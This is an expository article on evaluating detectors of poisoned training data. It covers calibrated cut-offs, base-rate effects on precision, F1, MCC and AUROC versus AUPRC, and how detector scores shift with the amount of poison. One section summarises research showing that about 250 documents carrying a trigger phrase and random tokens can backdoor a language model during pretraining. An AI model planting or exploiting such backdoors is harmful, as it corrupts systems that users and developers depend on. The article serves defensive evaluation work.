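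1. Calculate the score for each of n trusted clean images. *RPP* mostly uses 100.
2. Choose a target false positive rate, α. *RPP* uses 5%.
3. Multiply α by n + 1 and round up. Here that is 5.05, which becomes 6.
4. Use the sixth-lowest trusted score as the cut-off, and flag any inspected image that scores at or below it.

A new clean image's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions around the 100 trusted scores. Six of those positions are below the cut-off, so the chance of a false alarm is 6/101, or 5.9%. *RPP* gives the general limit as α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6.0% here.

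That limit is an average over all the sets of 100 trusted images the defender might have drawn. *RPP* presents it in the main theorem as holding for the particular set in hand, but an appendix gives the distribution of the actual rate, which is Beta(6, 95) in this case. Under that distribution, about 44% of calibration sets would produce a false positive rate above 6.0%, and one in twenty would produce a rate above 10%. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a paper on detecting backdoored models, is more careful and treats the false positive rate for a given calibration set as a random quantity.

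Xian and colleagues' stricter rule adds a safety margin so that the limit holds with a chosen probability for the defender's particular set of trusted images. The margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of trusted images and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 trusted images, a 5% limit and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the cut-off can flag at most 0.7% of the trusted images. For the bell-curve detector, this would lower sensitivity from about 64% to 32%. A 1% limit would require more than 18,000 trusted images just to bring the margin below 1%.

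Neither rule promises anything about sensitivity. Xian and colleagues point out that no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about the poison.

Both rules also assume that the trusted images and the clean images under inspection are interchangeable. This is hard to arrange because the network has trained on the inspected images and usually not on the trusted ones. *RPP* reports rates of 4.0% to 5.5% when both the inspected and trusted images came from a pool of clean images set aside beforehand. In its attack tests on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, the rate ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% and exceeded 6.0% for seven of the ten attacks. These figures are averages over several runs, so an unlucky calibration set probably doesn't explain the highest ones. *RPP* doesn't explain the excess, but a plausible cause is that the network's outputs are steadier on images it has already seen, which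 would make clean training images look like poison.

Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with SCR, which uses 30 trusted images per class to set a cut-off with a target false positive rate of 1%. But SCR fits its scoring direction to the inspected images, so chance patterns in them can raise their scores above those of the trusted images. Without SCR's initial screening of classes, the false positive rate averaged 47% to 63%, depending on the dataset.

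Sometimes a mismatch makes the cut-off too high instead. Xiang and colleagues calibrate on a small number of clean models trained with little data, and they expect these to look more suspicious than real clean models. The limit on false alarms should therefore still hold, but the detector may miss more backdoors.

### Choosing the cut-off with the answers in hand

An evaluator who has the list of planted images can try every cut-off and report the one with the highest Youden's index. Some evaluators instead use F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also depend on how rare the poison is. The result measures how well the scores could separate planted images from clean ones, but a defender without the list wouldn't know where to put the cut-off.

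Applied to the bell-curve detector, the different rules give these results within the dog class.

| How the cut-off is set | Cats flagged | Sensitivity | Dogs flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 150 (100 poisons assumed) | 130 | 26% | 20 | 99.6% |
| Remove 750 (500 assumed, the true number) | 360 | 72% | 390 | 92.2% |
| Remove 1,500 (1,000 assumed) | 442 | 88% | 1,058 | 78.8% |
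| Conformal, α = 5%, typical set of 100 trusted dogs | 335 | 67% | 297 | 94.1% |
| Highest Youden's index, using the answers | 421 | 84% | 793 | 84.1% |

Measuring sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate also requires knowing which images are clean, because the evaluator has to find the cut-off that flags exactly 1% of them. It is still a fair way to compare scoring methods, but a paper that reports it should also give the result from a rule that a defender could follow without that knowledge.

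Knowing the correct answers can influence the choice of other settings too. *RPP* chose its α of 5% after comparing true and false positive rates at 5% and 10%, and it used noise levels of 0.1 for handwritten digits, 0.6 for house numbers and 1.0 for CIFAR-10. Its results held up across a fairly wide range of noise levels, so the effect may be small. It is safer to choose every setting on one group of attacks and report scores on another.

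### Comparing detectors with different information

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors. They gave SCR and six of the others 30 trusted images per class, or 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. FLARE and SPECTRE used no trusted images, but they gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples. Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to identify the target class, though it needs an estimate of the amount of poison.

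Knowing the class greatly helped SPECTRE's specificity, because it couldn't flag clean images in any other class. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE missed 26 of 500 poisoned images and flagged about 25 clean ones, and the two figures nearly match for other attacks too. The evaluators therefore seem to have used the number of poisoned images as the number to remove, instead of the usual 1.5 times that number. Removing fewer images would have improved specificity further but probably reduced sensitivity somewhat.

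This pattern also suggests that the 32.90% false positive rate Yang and colleagues list for SPECTRE on an attack called COMBAT is probably a misprint. The target class held only 2,500 clean images, 5.3% of the total, so a detector confined to that class couldn't have reached that rate. SPECTRE's 1,562 misses imply a rate of 3.29%. With that correction, its average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 falls from 3.09% to about 0.6%, below SCR's 1.96%.

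SCR caught 98.2% of the BadNets poison, compared with 94.8% for SPECTRE, but it flagged about 996 images while SPECTRE flagged 500. To find out which detector ranks images better, an evaluator would have to compare the 500 images each ranks highest within the target class.

Detectors with the same information can also be hard to compare if they operate at different cut-offs. PSBD and SCR had the same trusted images, and PSBD caught all 500 BadNets poisons while SCR caught 491. But PSBD also flagged about 5,600 clean images, compared with 505 for SCR. Yang and colleagues put only the highest sensitivity for each attack in bold, so PSBD's result is the one highlighted for BadNets.

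One solution is to compare only detectors that need the same information. Zhao and Wressnegger did this, testing their method against four others that also use no trusted images. An evaluator comparing all detectors in one table should list what each received and report sensitivity at the same false positive rate, measured over the same classes. Outperforming a detector that received more information is a strong result, but doing worse than one may only reflect the missing information. Evaluators should also test methods that need the number of poisons with half and double the true number, since a defender's guess could easily be that far off.

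## What a flag means when poison is rare

After running a detector, a defender wants to know what share of the flagged samples are poisoned. This share is the precision. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of poisoned samples in the data under inspection. When poison is rare, precision can be very low even if sensitivity and specificity are high.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned samples and flags 1% of clean ones, and a defender runs it on a million samples. If 10,000 of them are poisoned, the detector flags 9,500 poisoned samples and 9,900 clean ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 49%. If only 1,000 are poisoned, it flags 950 poisoned samples and 9,990 clean ones, and precision drops to 9%. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the samples are clean in both cases.

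| Base rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision | False positive rate at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.0095% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same results without the counts. The probability that a flagged sample is poisoned is the probability that a sample is both poisoned and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged at all:

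precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

### The same calculation in odds

The formula is easier to use when written as odds. Divide the probability that a flag is right by the probability that it is wrong, and the denominators cancel:

odds that a flag is right = odds of poison before the flag × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

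For the detector above, sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is 95, so a flag multiplies the odds of poison by 95. At a 1% base rate, the odds are 1 to 99 before a flag and 95 to 99 after it, which is slightly less than even.

Half the flags are right when the false positive rate equals the sensitivity multiplied by the starting odds. The last column of the table lists this rate. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so when poison is rare, this rate is at most about the base rate. A defender who wants 90% of the flags to be right needs a false positive rate one-ninth as high, which is at most about 0.11% at a 1% base rate.

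The false positive rate and the base rate must describe the same set of samples. In the running example of 500 patterned cats, the detector's false positive rate is 0.3% over the whole dataset, where 1% of images are poisoned, and 3% within the dog class, where 9.1% are poisoned. Either pair gives odds of 3 to 1 that a flagged image is poisoned, or a precision of 75%. Combining the dog class's 3% with the dataset's 1% would wrongly give a precision of 23%, and combining the dataset's 0.3% with the dog class's 9.1% would wrongly give 97%.

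### Axelsson and intrusion detection

People who estimate such probabilities by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains its consequences for software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. The paper starts with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

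Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. With perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. With a sensitivity of 70%, the figure would still be 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect sensitivity. The false positive rate is therefore what limits the usefulness of such a system. When Axelsson compared published results with his requirement of 1 in 100,000, several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close.

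The same arithmetic applies to poison detection, but some of Axelsson's assumptions don't. He calls his base rate subjective, since he had no measured frequency of intrusions. He also assumes that one security officer, who probably has other duties, must respond to the alarms. Citing studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, he suggests that the officer would start ignoring the alarms if half were false. A defender with a poisoned dataset can delete every flagged image without looking at it, so a precision of 50% may be tolerable.

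Axelsson also points out that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the sensitivity. The same is true of unflagged training samples. In the running example, 99.9% of the unflagged images are clean, but 99% of all the images were clean to begin with.

### Precision in published scores

Yang and colleagues list sensitivity and false positive rates for nine detectors in their main table. They give precision only for their own method, SCR, in an appendix, so readers have to calculate it for the other detectors. Their BadNets test on CIFAR-10 used a 1% base rate, or 500 poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones.

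| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100% | 11.31% | 500 | 5,598 | 8% |
| SCR | 98.2% | 1.02% | 491 | 505 | 49% |
| Confusion Training | 95.2% | 4.00% | 476 | 1,980 | 19% |
| SPECTRE | 94.8% | 0.05% | 474 | 25 | 95% |
| AGPD | 70.8% | 0.00% | 354 | 2 or fewer | over 99% |

PSBD looks for unusual shifts in a network's predictions when parts of the network are switched off at random. It has perfect sensitivity, but 11 of every 12 images it flags are clean. AGPD, which uses the gradients of a network's activations, almost never flags a clean image but misses 146 poisoned ones. SPECTRE's 95% overstates its performance because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

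About half of SCR's flags are wrong, even though its specificity is almost 99% and its sensitivity is 98%. Any detector with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms on this dataset.

A lower false positive rate can still come with lower precision if less of the data is poisoned. Against FTrojan, an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, SCR caught all the poison with a false positive rate of 2.12%, twice its rate against BadNets. Because 5% of the dataset was poisoned, its precision was still 71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the BAAT attack poisoned only 0.1% of the data. SCR again caught all the poison, and its false positive rate was 0.11%, but its precision was 48%.

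Han and colleagues state the errors of their detector, SAGE, in a way that could easily cause confusion. They report the "false-positive rate among removed examples", which is the share of removed samples that were clean, or 1 minus precision. Against one clean-label attack, SAGE caught an average of 489.6 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and removed 995.1 images in total. Han and colleagues' figure for this result is 50.8%, although SAGE removed only 1.02% of the clean images. SCR's counts for BadNets were almost the same, so similar performance appears as 1.02% in one paper and 50.8% in the other. (The attacks were different, and SAGE had 20 images verified as clean and two verified as poisoned, so this isn't a fair contest between the methods.)

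Precision should also be compared with the base rate, which is the precision of flagging at random. Han and colleagues tested a method called EPIC, which drops images whose effect on training sets them apart from the rest. Against one attack that poisoned 1% of the data, it removed 20,174 images on average, of which about 60 were poisoned, a precision of 0.3%. Removing the same number at random would have caught about 200.

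### Poisoned documents in a language model's corpus

Most of these image tests have base rates between 0.1% and 5%. The rate may be thousands of times lower in the web pages and other documents that developers use for pretraining, the long initial training of a large language model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when the model and its corpus are larger. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus. Each contained the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

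A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. So as the corpus grows, the base rate falls but the attack still works. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, where the number of poisoned examples largely determined success even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in clean ones lowers the odds that a flag is right by a factor of 100.

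Souly and colleagues express the base rate as a share of tokens. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. For a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents, the relevant base rate is the share of documents, which depends on how long the clean ones are. The table below assumes, for illustration, that clean documents average 1,000 tokens and that the filter has 95% sensitivity.

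| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents (assumed) | 12 million | 260 million |
| Poisoned share of documents | 0.0021% | 0.0001% |
| Clean documents flagged at a 1% false positive rate | 120,000 | 2.6 million |
| False positive rate at which half the flags are right | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

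If clean documents averaged 500 tokens instead, there would be twice as many of them. The poisoned share of tokens would stay the same, but the poisoned share of documents would halve, and the filter would need half the false positive rate. Quoting the token share for a filter that classifies documents could therefore make its task look easier or harder than it is.

With a 1% false positive rate, about one flag in 11,000 would be correct for the larger model. Reading the flagged documents at one a minute would take a person more than 20 years of full-time work, so manual review isn't feasible. It is feasible to delete them all unread, which would remove 1% of the corpus and leave about 12 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to install this backdoor. However, other backdoors might need fewer documents, and an attacker who expected the filter could plant more.

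Using several filters in a row would improve precision if their errors were independent. Each flag would multiply a document's odds of being poisoned by 95, so in the larger corpus about 45% of documents flagged by three such filters would be poisoned. The three together would still catch 86% of the poison. But filters often respond to the same oddities in a document, such as strings of random characters. Their false alarms would then overlap, and the second and third flags would add much less information.

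Fine-tuning datasets can have much higher base rates of poison because they are smaller and an attacker may supply a large part of the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker offers fine-tuning data that raises a model's score on a popular test and also installs a backdoor. Wu, Hong and colleagues poisoned between 2% and 10% of the examples. At those rates, a filter with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 66% to 91%. The same filter could be useful for checking a fine-tuning set but hopeless for picking out documents to investigate in a pretraining corpus.

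### Tests with equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples

For convenience, an evaluator might test a detector on 500 poisoned samples and 500 clean ones. This doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity, as long as the evaluator picks the clean samples at random and runs the detector the same way as on the full dataset. But the base rate is 50%, so the measured precision is much too high. The detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99% in this test, and 49% on a dataset with 1% poison.

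*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns about the same problem with medical tests. It advises checking whether a disease is as common in a study as in the population where doctors will use the test, because precision, accuracy and F1 all change with prevalence.

A reader can correct a precision from a balanced test for the base rate in a real dataset. Half the examples in a balanced test are poisoned, so the odds that a flag is right equal sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A precision of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying by the odds of poison in the real dataset, which are 1 to 99 at a 1% base rate, gives even odds, or a precision of 50%. At a 0.1% base rate, the precision is 9%. If the test was unbalanced but still had a larger share of poison than the real dataset, the reader also has to divide by the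 odds of poison in the test.

This correction can't fix a false positive rate measured on too few clean samples. If a detector flags none of 500 clean images, its measured false positive rate is 0 and its calculated precision is 100%. But a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. With that false positive rate and 95% sensitivity, its precision would be only 14% on a dataset with 0.1% poison. Clean samples are usually plentiful, so an evaluator has little reason to discard most of them.

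### Datasets with no poison

On an unpoisoned dataset, every flag is wrong, so precision and F1 are both 0% whether the detector flags one image or 10,000. An evaluator should report the number of clean samples flagged and the false positive rate, for the whole dataset and for the worst-affected class. Reporting how many runs produced any flags also helps, since a detector that flags 5,000 images in one run out of ten has the same average as one that flags 500 in every run.

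Yang and colleagues ran SCR on the original versions of their three datasets, and it flagged nothing because no class passed its initial screening. This is a good result, but three datasets are too few to show how often SCR would raise a false alarm on others.

A false alarm about a whole dataset matters because a defender usually doesn't know whether any poison is present. Bayes' theorem applies to datasets as it does to samples. Suppose one dataset in 100 is poisoned, and a detector flags something in every poisoned dataset and in 5% of clean ones. If it flags something in a new dataset, the chance that the dataset is poisoned is 17%. A detector that always removes a fixed share of the images, as spectral signatures does, flags something in every dataset, so its flags leave that chance at 1%.

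### F1 and the Matthews correlation

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with a single number, such as F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's flags. It is 1 for perfect detection, about 0 for random flagging and −1 if the detector misclassifies every example.

*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, a review of fall detectors, gives MCC as the geometric mean of informedness and markedness when both are positive. Informedness is another name for Youden's index, which doesn't depend on the base rate. Markedness is precision plus the share of unflagged samples that are clean, minus 1. The base rate therefore affects MCC only through markedness.

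| Base rate | Precision | F1 | MCC | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

All the rows are for the detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. Once poison is very rare, F1 falls almost in proportion to precision, while MCC falls more slowly. Equally good detectors can therefore have an MCC of 0.68 at a 1% base rate and 0.29 at 0.1%. Writers sometimes call MCC robust to imbalanced data, which a reader could easily misread as meaning that its value doesn't change with the base rate.

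Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that accuracy and F1 can be misleadingly high on imbalanced data, while MCC is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. F1 is most inflated when the positive class is common. A useless detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 in a balanced test, but only 0.02 when 1% of the examples are poisoned. F1 is therefore less misleading than usual when poison is rare and the evaluator treats it as the positive class.

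One clear advantage of MCC for poison detection is that it doesn't change when you swap the positive and negative classes. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* points out that F1 does. In the running example, MCC is 0.82 whichever class counts as positive.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also prefer MCC to informedness in a later paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. Someone might agree because, in the table, Youden's index is still 0.94 when 99% of the flags are wrong. But the index doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing tests with different base rates. A defender can't tell from either score how many clean samples the detector will flag, so a paper should print the four counts whichever score it uses.

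### The dispute over precision-recall curves

F1 and MCC each describe a detector at a single cut-off. To cover every cut-off, an evaluator can plot precision against sensitivity (recall) and calculate the area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is 1 for perfect detection and roughly the base rate for random scores.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can lead readers to misinterpret specificity when positives are rare. A false positive rate of 1% sits at the far left of a ROC plot and looks negligible, but it can mean more false alarms than real detections. A precision-recall plot makes those false alarms visible.

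Three hypothetical detectors from the previous section support their view. Each inspects 500 patterned cats and 5,000 dogs and has an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.921. The second scores 421 cats above every dog, and its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 0.88. The first, whose scores form two overlapping bell curves, has an AUPRC of 0.65. The third scores 395 odd-looking dogs above every cat, and its AUPRC is 0.35. A defender who can tolerate discarding only a few dogs would rank the detectors in that order, which AUROC does not show.

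McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is generally the better measure when positives are rare. They show that both areas average the false positive rate over cut-offs set at the scores of the positive samples. AUROC weights these rates equally, while AUPRC divides each one by the share of all samples that score above the cut-off, so errors among the highest-scoring samples count for more.

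Suppose a clean image scores just above a poisoned one, and an improved detector swaps the two. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but AUPRC rises more if they are near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors are serious, not on rarity alone. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and only the top of the ranking matters, as in choosing molecules for expensive drug experiments. They recommend AUROC when missed positives are a serious problem, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the classifier.

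McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim they reject. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues from simulations and a real case that the preference for precision-recall curves is based on a misinterpretation.

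The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier focus mainly on what people see in a plot, while McDermott and colleagues focus on which single number to use when choosing between models. McDermott and colleagues accept that a precision-recall curve may communicate more than a ROC curve in some settings.

For poison detection, AUPRC's bigger drawback is that it changes with the base rate. The bell-curve detector has an AUPRC of 0.92 in a balanced test, 0.27 at a 1% base rate and about 0.06 at 0.1%, while its AUROC stays at 0.921. AUPRCs from papers with different poisoning rates are therefore not comparable. Sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate avoids this problem and still reflects the top of the ranking. It also ranks the three detectors in the same order as AUPRC. An evaluator could report that sensitivity with the precision it implies at several plausible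 base rates.

### When mostly wrong flags are good enough

Low precision matters little if the defender plans to delete the flagged samples and has plenty of clean data. SCR's 505 false alarms in the BadNets test are half its flags but only 1% of the clean images. SAGE, using its default set of 22 verified images, removed at most 2% of CIFAR-10 when tested against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean.

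The precision needed to justify deleting flagged samples depends on the harm h from leaving one poisoned sample in the data and the harm c from losing one clean sample. Deletion is worthwhile when precision × h is greater than (1 − precision) × c, so precision must exceed c / (c + h). If h is 100 times c, a precision of 1% is enough, and even PSBD's 8% would justify deletion. For the filter on the larger text corpus, h would have to be about 11,000 times c. This is only a rough guide, because a backdoor depends on many poisoned samples together and the harm from losing a clean sample grows as more of them are deleted.

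Low precision is harder to accept when a false alarm does more harm than deleting a clean image. A hospital might have to ask a specialist to check each flagged scan, and a company might use the flags to accuse a data supplier of sabotage. Deletion also does more harm if the false alarms fall in a small class. If all 505 of SCR's false alarms were in the target class, as they would be if no other class passed its screening, the defender would lose about a tenth of that class's clean images.

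In tests by Han and colleagues, a defender deleted the images that SAGE or EPIC flagged and then retrained the model. One attack succeeded in 5% of trials with either method, but SAGE had removed an average of 897 images and EPIC had removed 20,174, or 40% of the dataset.

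## When the amount of poison changes the scores themselves

The previous section's tables kept sensitivity at 95% and the false positive rate at 1% at every base rate. Textbooks on medical testing usually do the same, because a blood test's reaction to one patient's blood doesn't depend on how many other patients are ill. The assumption is also reasonable for a filter that someone built elsewhere and no longer adjusts. But many poisoned-sample detectors train a network on the suspect data and then look for clusters or unusual directions in the same data, so changing the amount of poison changes the detector itself.

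### Why a little poison is hard to find

Chan and Ong give a simple model of this. Their detector uses input gradients, which measure how much the network's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the model, the gradient of an image labelled with the target class is

z = θμ + g

Here g is random noise with variance η in every direction, and μ is a fixed signal the trigger produces. The variable θ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, so the signal is present with probability ε, the poisoned share of the class.

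To recover μ, the detector looks for the direction in which the gradients have the largest mean square. Perpendicular to μ there is only noise, so the mean square is η. Along μ, each poisoned image adds ‖μ‖², the squared length of the signal. Since a share ε of the images are poisoned, the mean square along μ is ε‖μ‖² + η. Equivalently, μ is the leading eigenvector of the gradients' second-moment matrix, with eigenvalue ε‖μ‖² + η, and all the other eigenvalues are η. The gap between the leading eigenvalue and the rest is ε‖μ‖², which shrinks in proportion to ε.

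Suppose η is 1 and ‖μ‖² is 25, and the attacker plants either 500 or 50 patterned cats among the 5,000 dogs.

| | 500 cats | 50 cats |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the class (ε) | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| Eigenvalue along μ | 3.27 | 1.25 |
| Other eigenvalues | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 2.27 | 0.25 |
| Gap needed with this many images | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With unlimited data, any gap above zero would be enough. With about 5,000 images, some directions look important by chance, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this can happen in many directions. The last row comes from a standard result in random-matrix theory. The leading direction in a sample points towards μ only if the gap is larger than η√(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of images.

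With 500 cats, the gap is three times what the detector needs. The poisoned and clean images are about 4.2 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, so a cut-off halfway between them gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 98%. With 50 cats, the leading direction is mostly noise, and scores along it are little better than random. The change happens at about 160 cats, or 3% of the class. Real gradients are messier, and the 25 is only an illustration, but the model shows how the same detector can go from very good to useless when there is less poison.

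Chan and Ong also prove an upper limit on the number of misclassified images. The limit is proportional to 1/‖μ‖ + η/(ε‖μ‖³), and going from 500 cats to 50 makes it 3.5 times as high. Actual errors needn't rise by that much, since this is only a limit.

The model keeps μ fixed, which probably overstates the detector's performance. With less poison, the network has fewer examples from which to learn the trigger. In Chan and Ong's cat-to-horse experiment, which used a faint overlaid picture as the trigger, the network classified 16.6% of triggered test cats correctly when they poisoned 10% of the source class, and 49.0% when they poisoned 5%. A weaker backdoor should leave a weaker signal in the gradients.

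### When poison is the majority

In this model, more poison always makes the direction easier to find. But the detector must then identify which of the two groups is the poison. Chan and Ong's filter labels the smaller group as poison, as does the simplest version of activation clustering.

Suppose a detector separates dogs from patterned cats perfectly. With 4,900 cats and 5,000 dogs in the class, it flags all the cats and no dogs, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. With 6,000 cats, it flags all 5,000 dogs and no cats, so its sensitivity and its specificity within the class both fall to 0%. Its specificity over the whole of CIFAR-10 would still be 88.6%, because it doesn't flag the other 39,000 clean images.

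Chan and Ong's filter has a related weakness. Before finding the direction, it subtracts the average gradient of the class to put the clean images near zero. They point out that this works because the large majority of the images are clean. If 90% of the class were poisoned, the average would lie close to the poisoned images, and the clean ones would stand out.

Chan and Ong didn't test such high rates, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid them. Still, poison can outnumber the clean images in one class while making up a modest share of the dataset. In CIFAR-10 this takes just over 5,000 relabelled images, or about 10% of the data. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) assume that an attacker can poison at most half of the training set. That limit still allows poison to be the majority in the target class, as it would be with 51 poisoned images and only 50 clean ones.

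### A detector that slips as poison increases

Progressive isolation, the method of Chen, Wu and Zhou, doesn't depend on which group is smaller, but its scores also get worse at high poisoning rates. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 5% to 30% of the whole dataset poisoned. Each entry below is sensitivity followed by the false positive rate.

| Poisoned share of dataset | BadNets | Blended | Dynamic | Trojan |
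|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 10% | 100% / 0% | 99.62% / 0.23% | 99.94% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 20% | 100% / 0.53% | 99.04% / 0.61% | 99.88% / 0% | 100% / 0.83% |
| 30% | 99.63% / 1.00% | 98.66% / 0.77% | 99.88% / 0% | 98.48% / 1.27% |

These losses in sensitivity are small, from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, but the counts change more noticeably. At 5% poison, the detector catches all 2,500 images poisoned with the Trojan trigger. At 30%, it misses about 228 of the 15,000 poisoned images and flags about 445 clean ones. Precision is still 97% because so many of the images are poisoned.

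The method's settings may explain the decline. It first treats the 1% of images with the lowest training loss as poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as clean. It then finds the parts of the network that respond most differently to the two groups, uses them to split the whole dataset, and repeats the process with a larger clean group. Chen, Wu and Zhou chose these percentages reasoning that poison is usually below 20% of the data. With more poison than that, some may get into the supposedly clean group and make the comparison less reliable. Repetition helps a lot, though. At 20% poison, the first round flagged roughly 30% of the clean images on average, and later rounds reduced this to below 1%.

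Chen, Wu and Zhou's table starts at 5% poison, so it doesn't cover cases where poison is rare. If 0.1% of CIFAR-10 were poisoned, there would be only 50 poisoned images, and at least 450 of the 500 images in the starting "poisoned" group would be clean. They also tested starting groups with up to 80% clean images, and sensitivity stayed above 99.6%, but 5% of the dataset was poisoned in that test, so there were still many poisoned images to detect.

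### A score that reverses

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found a much larger effect. They studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions, usually from web data without class labels. Their detectors compare the network's representation of an image with those of a random batch of other examples, and score the image by its k nearest neighbours (k = 16 by default).

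The simplest score, k-dist, is the distance to the 16th neighbour. SLOF divides an image's k-dist by the k-dist of each of its neighbours and averages the results, so a high value means the image has more empty space around it than its neighbours do. DAO adjusts SLOF for the local dimension of the data. LID estimates that dimension from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

The table gives each score's AUROC for a small patch trigger. The second column is the average number of poisoned images in a batch of 2,048, the size Huang and colleagues used for detection.

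| Poisoned share of dataset | Poisoned images per batch | LID | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.012 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

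LID separates the two groups almost perfectly at both 0.01% and 1% poison, but in opposite directions. Poisoned images have unusually high LID when they are very rare and unusually low LID when they are more common, so LID's AUROC must pass through 0.5 somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. This reversal happens within a single attack, whereas the distance-based score for traffic signs reversed from one attack to another.

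The other three scores work well until the poisoning rate reaches 10%. Huang and colleagues explain that a lone poisoned image has only clean neighbours, which are far away, but as the amount of poison grows, more of its neighbours are other poisoned images. This can't be the whole explanation, because a batch at 5% already has about 102 poisoned images, enough to fill every group of 16 neighbours, and the scores were still nearly perfect. The remedy does fit the explanation, though, because setting k to 256 makes the neighbourhood extend past the roughly 205 poisoned images in a typical batch at 10%.

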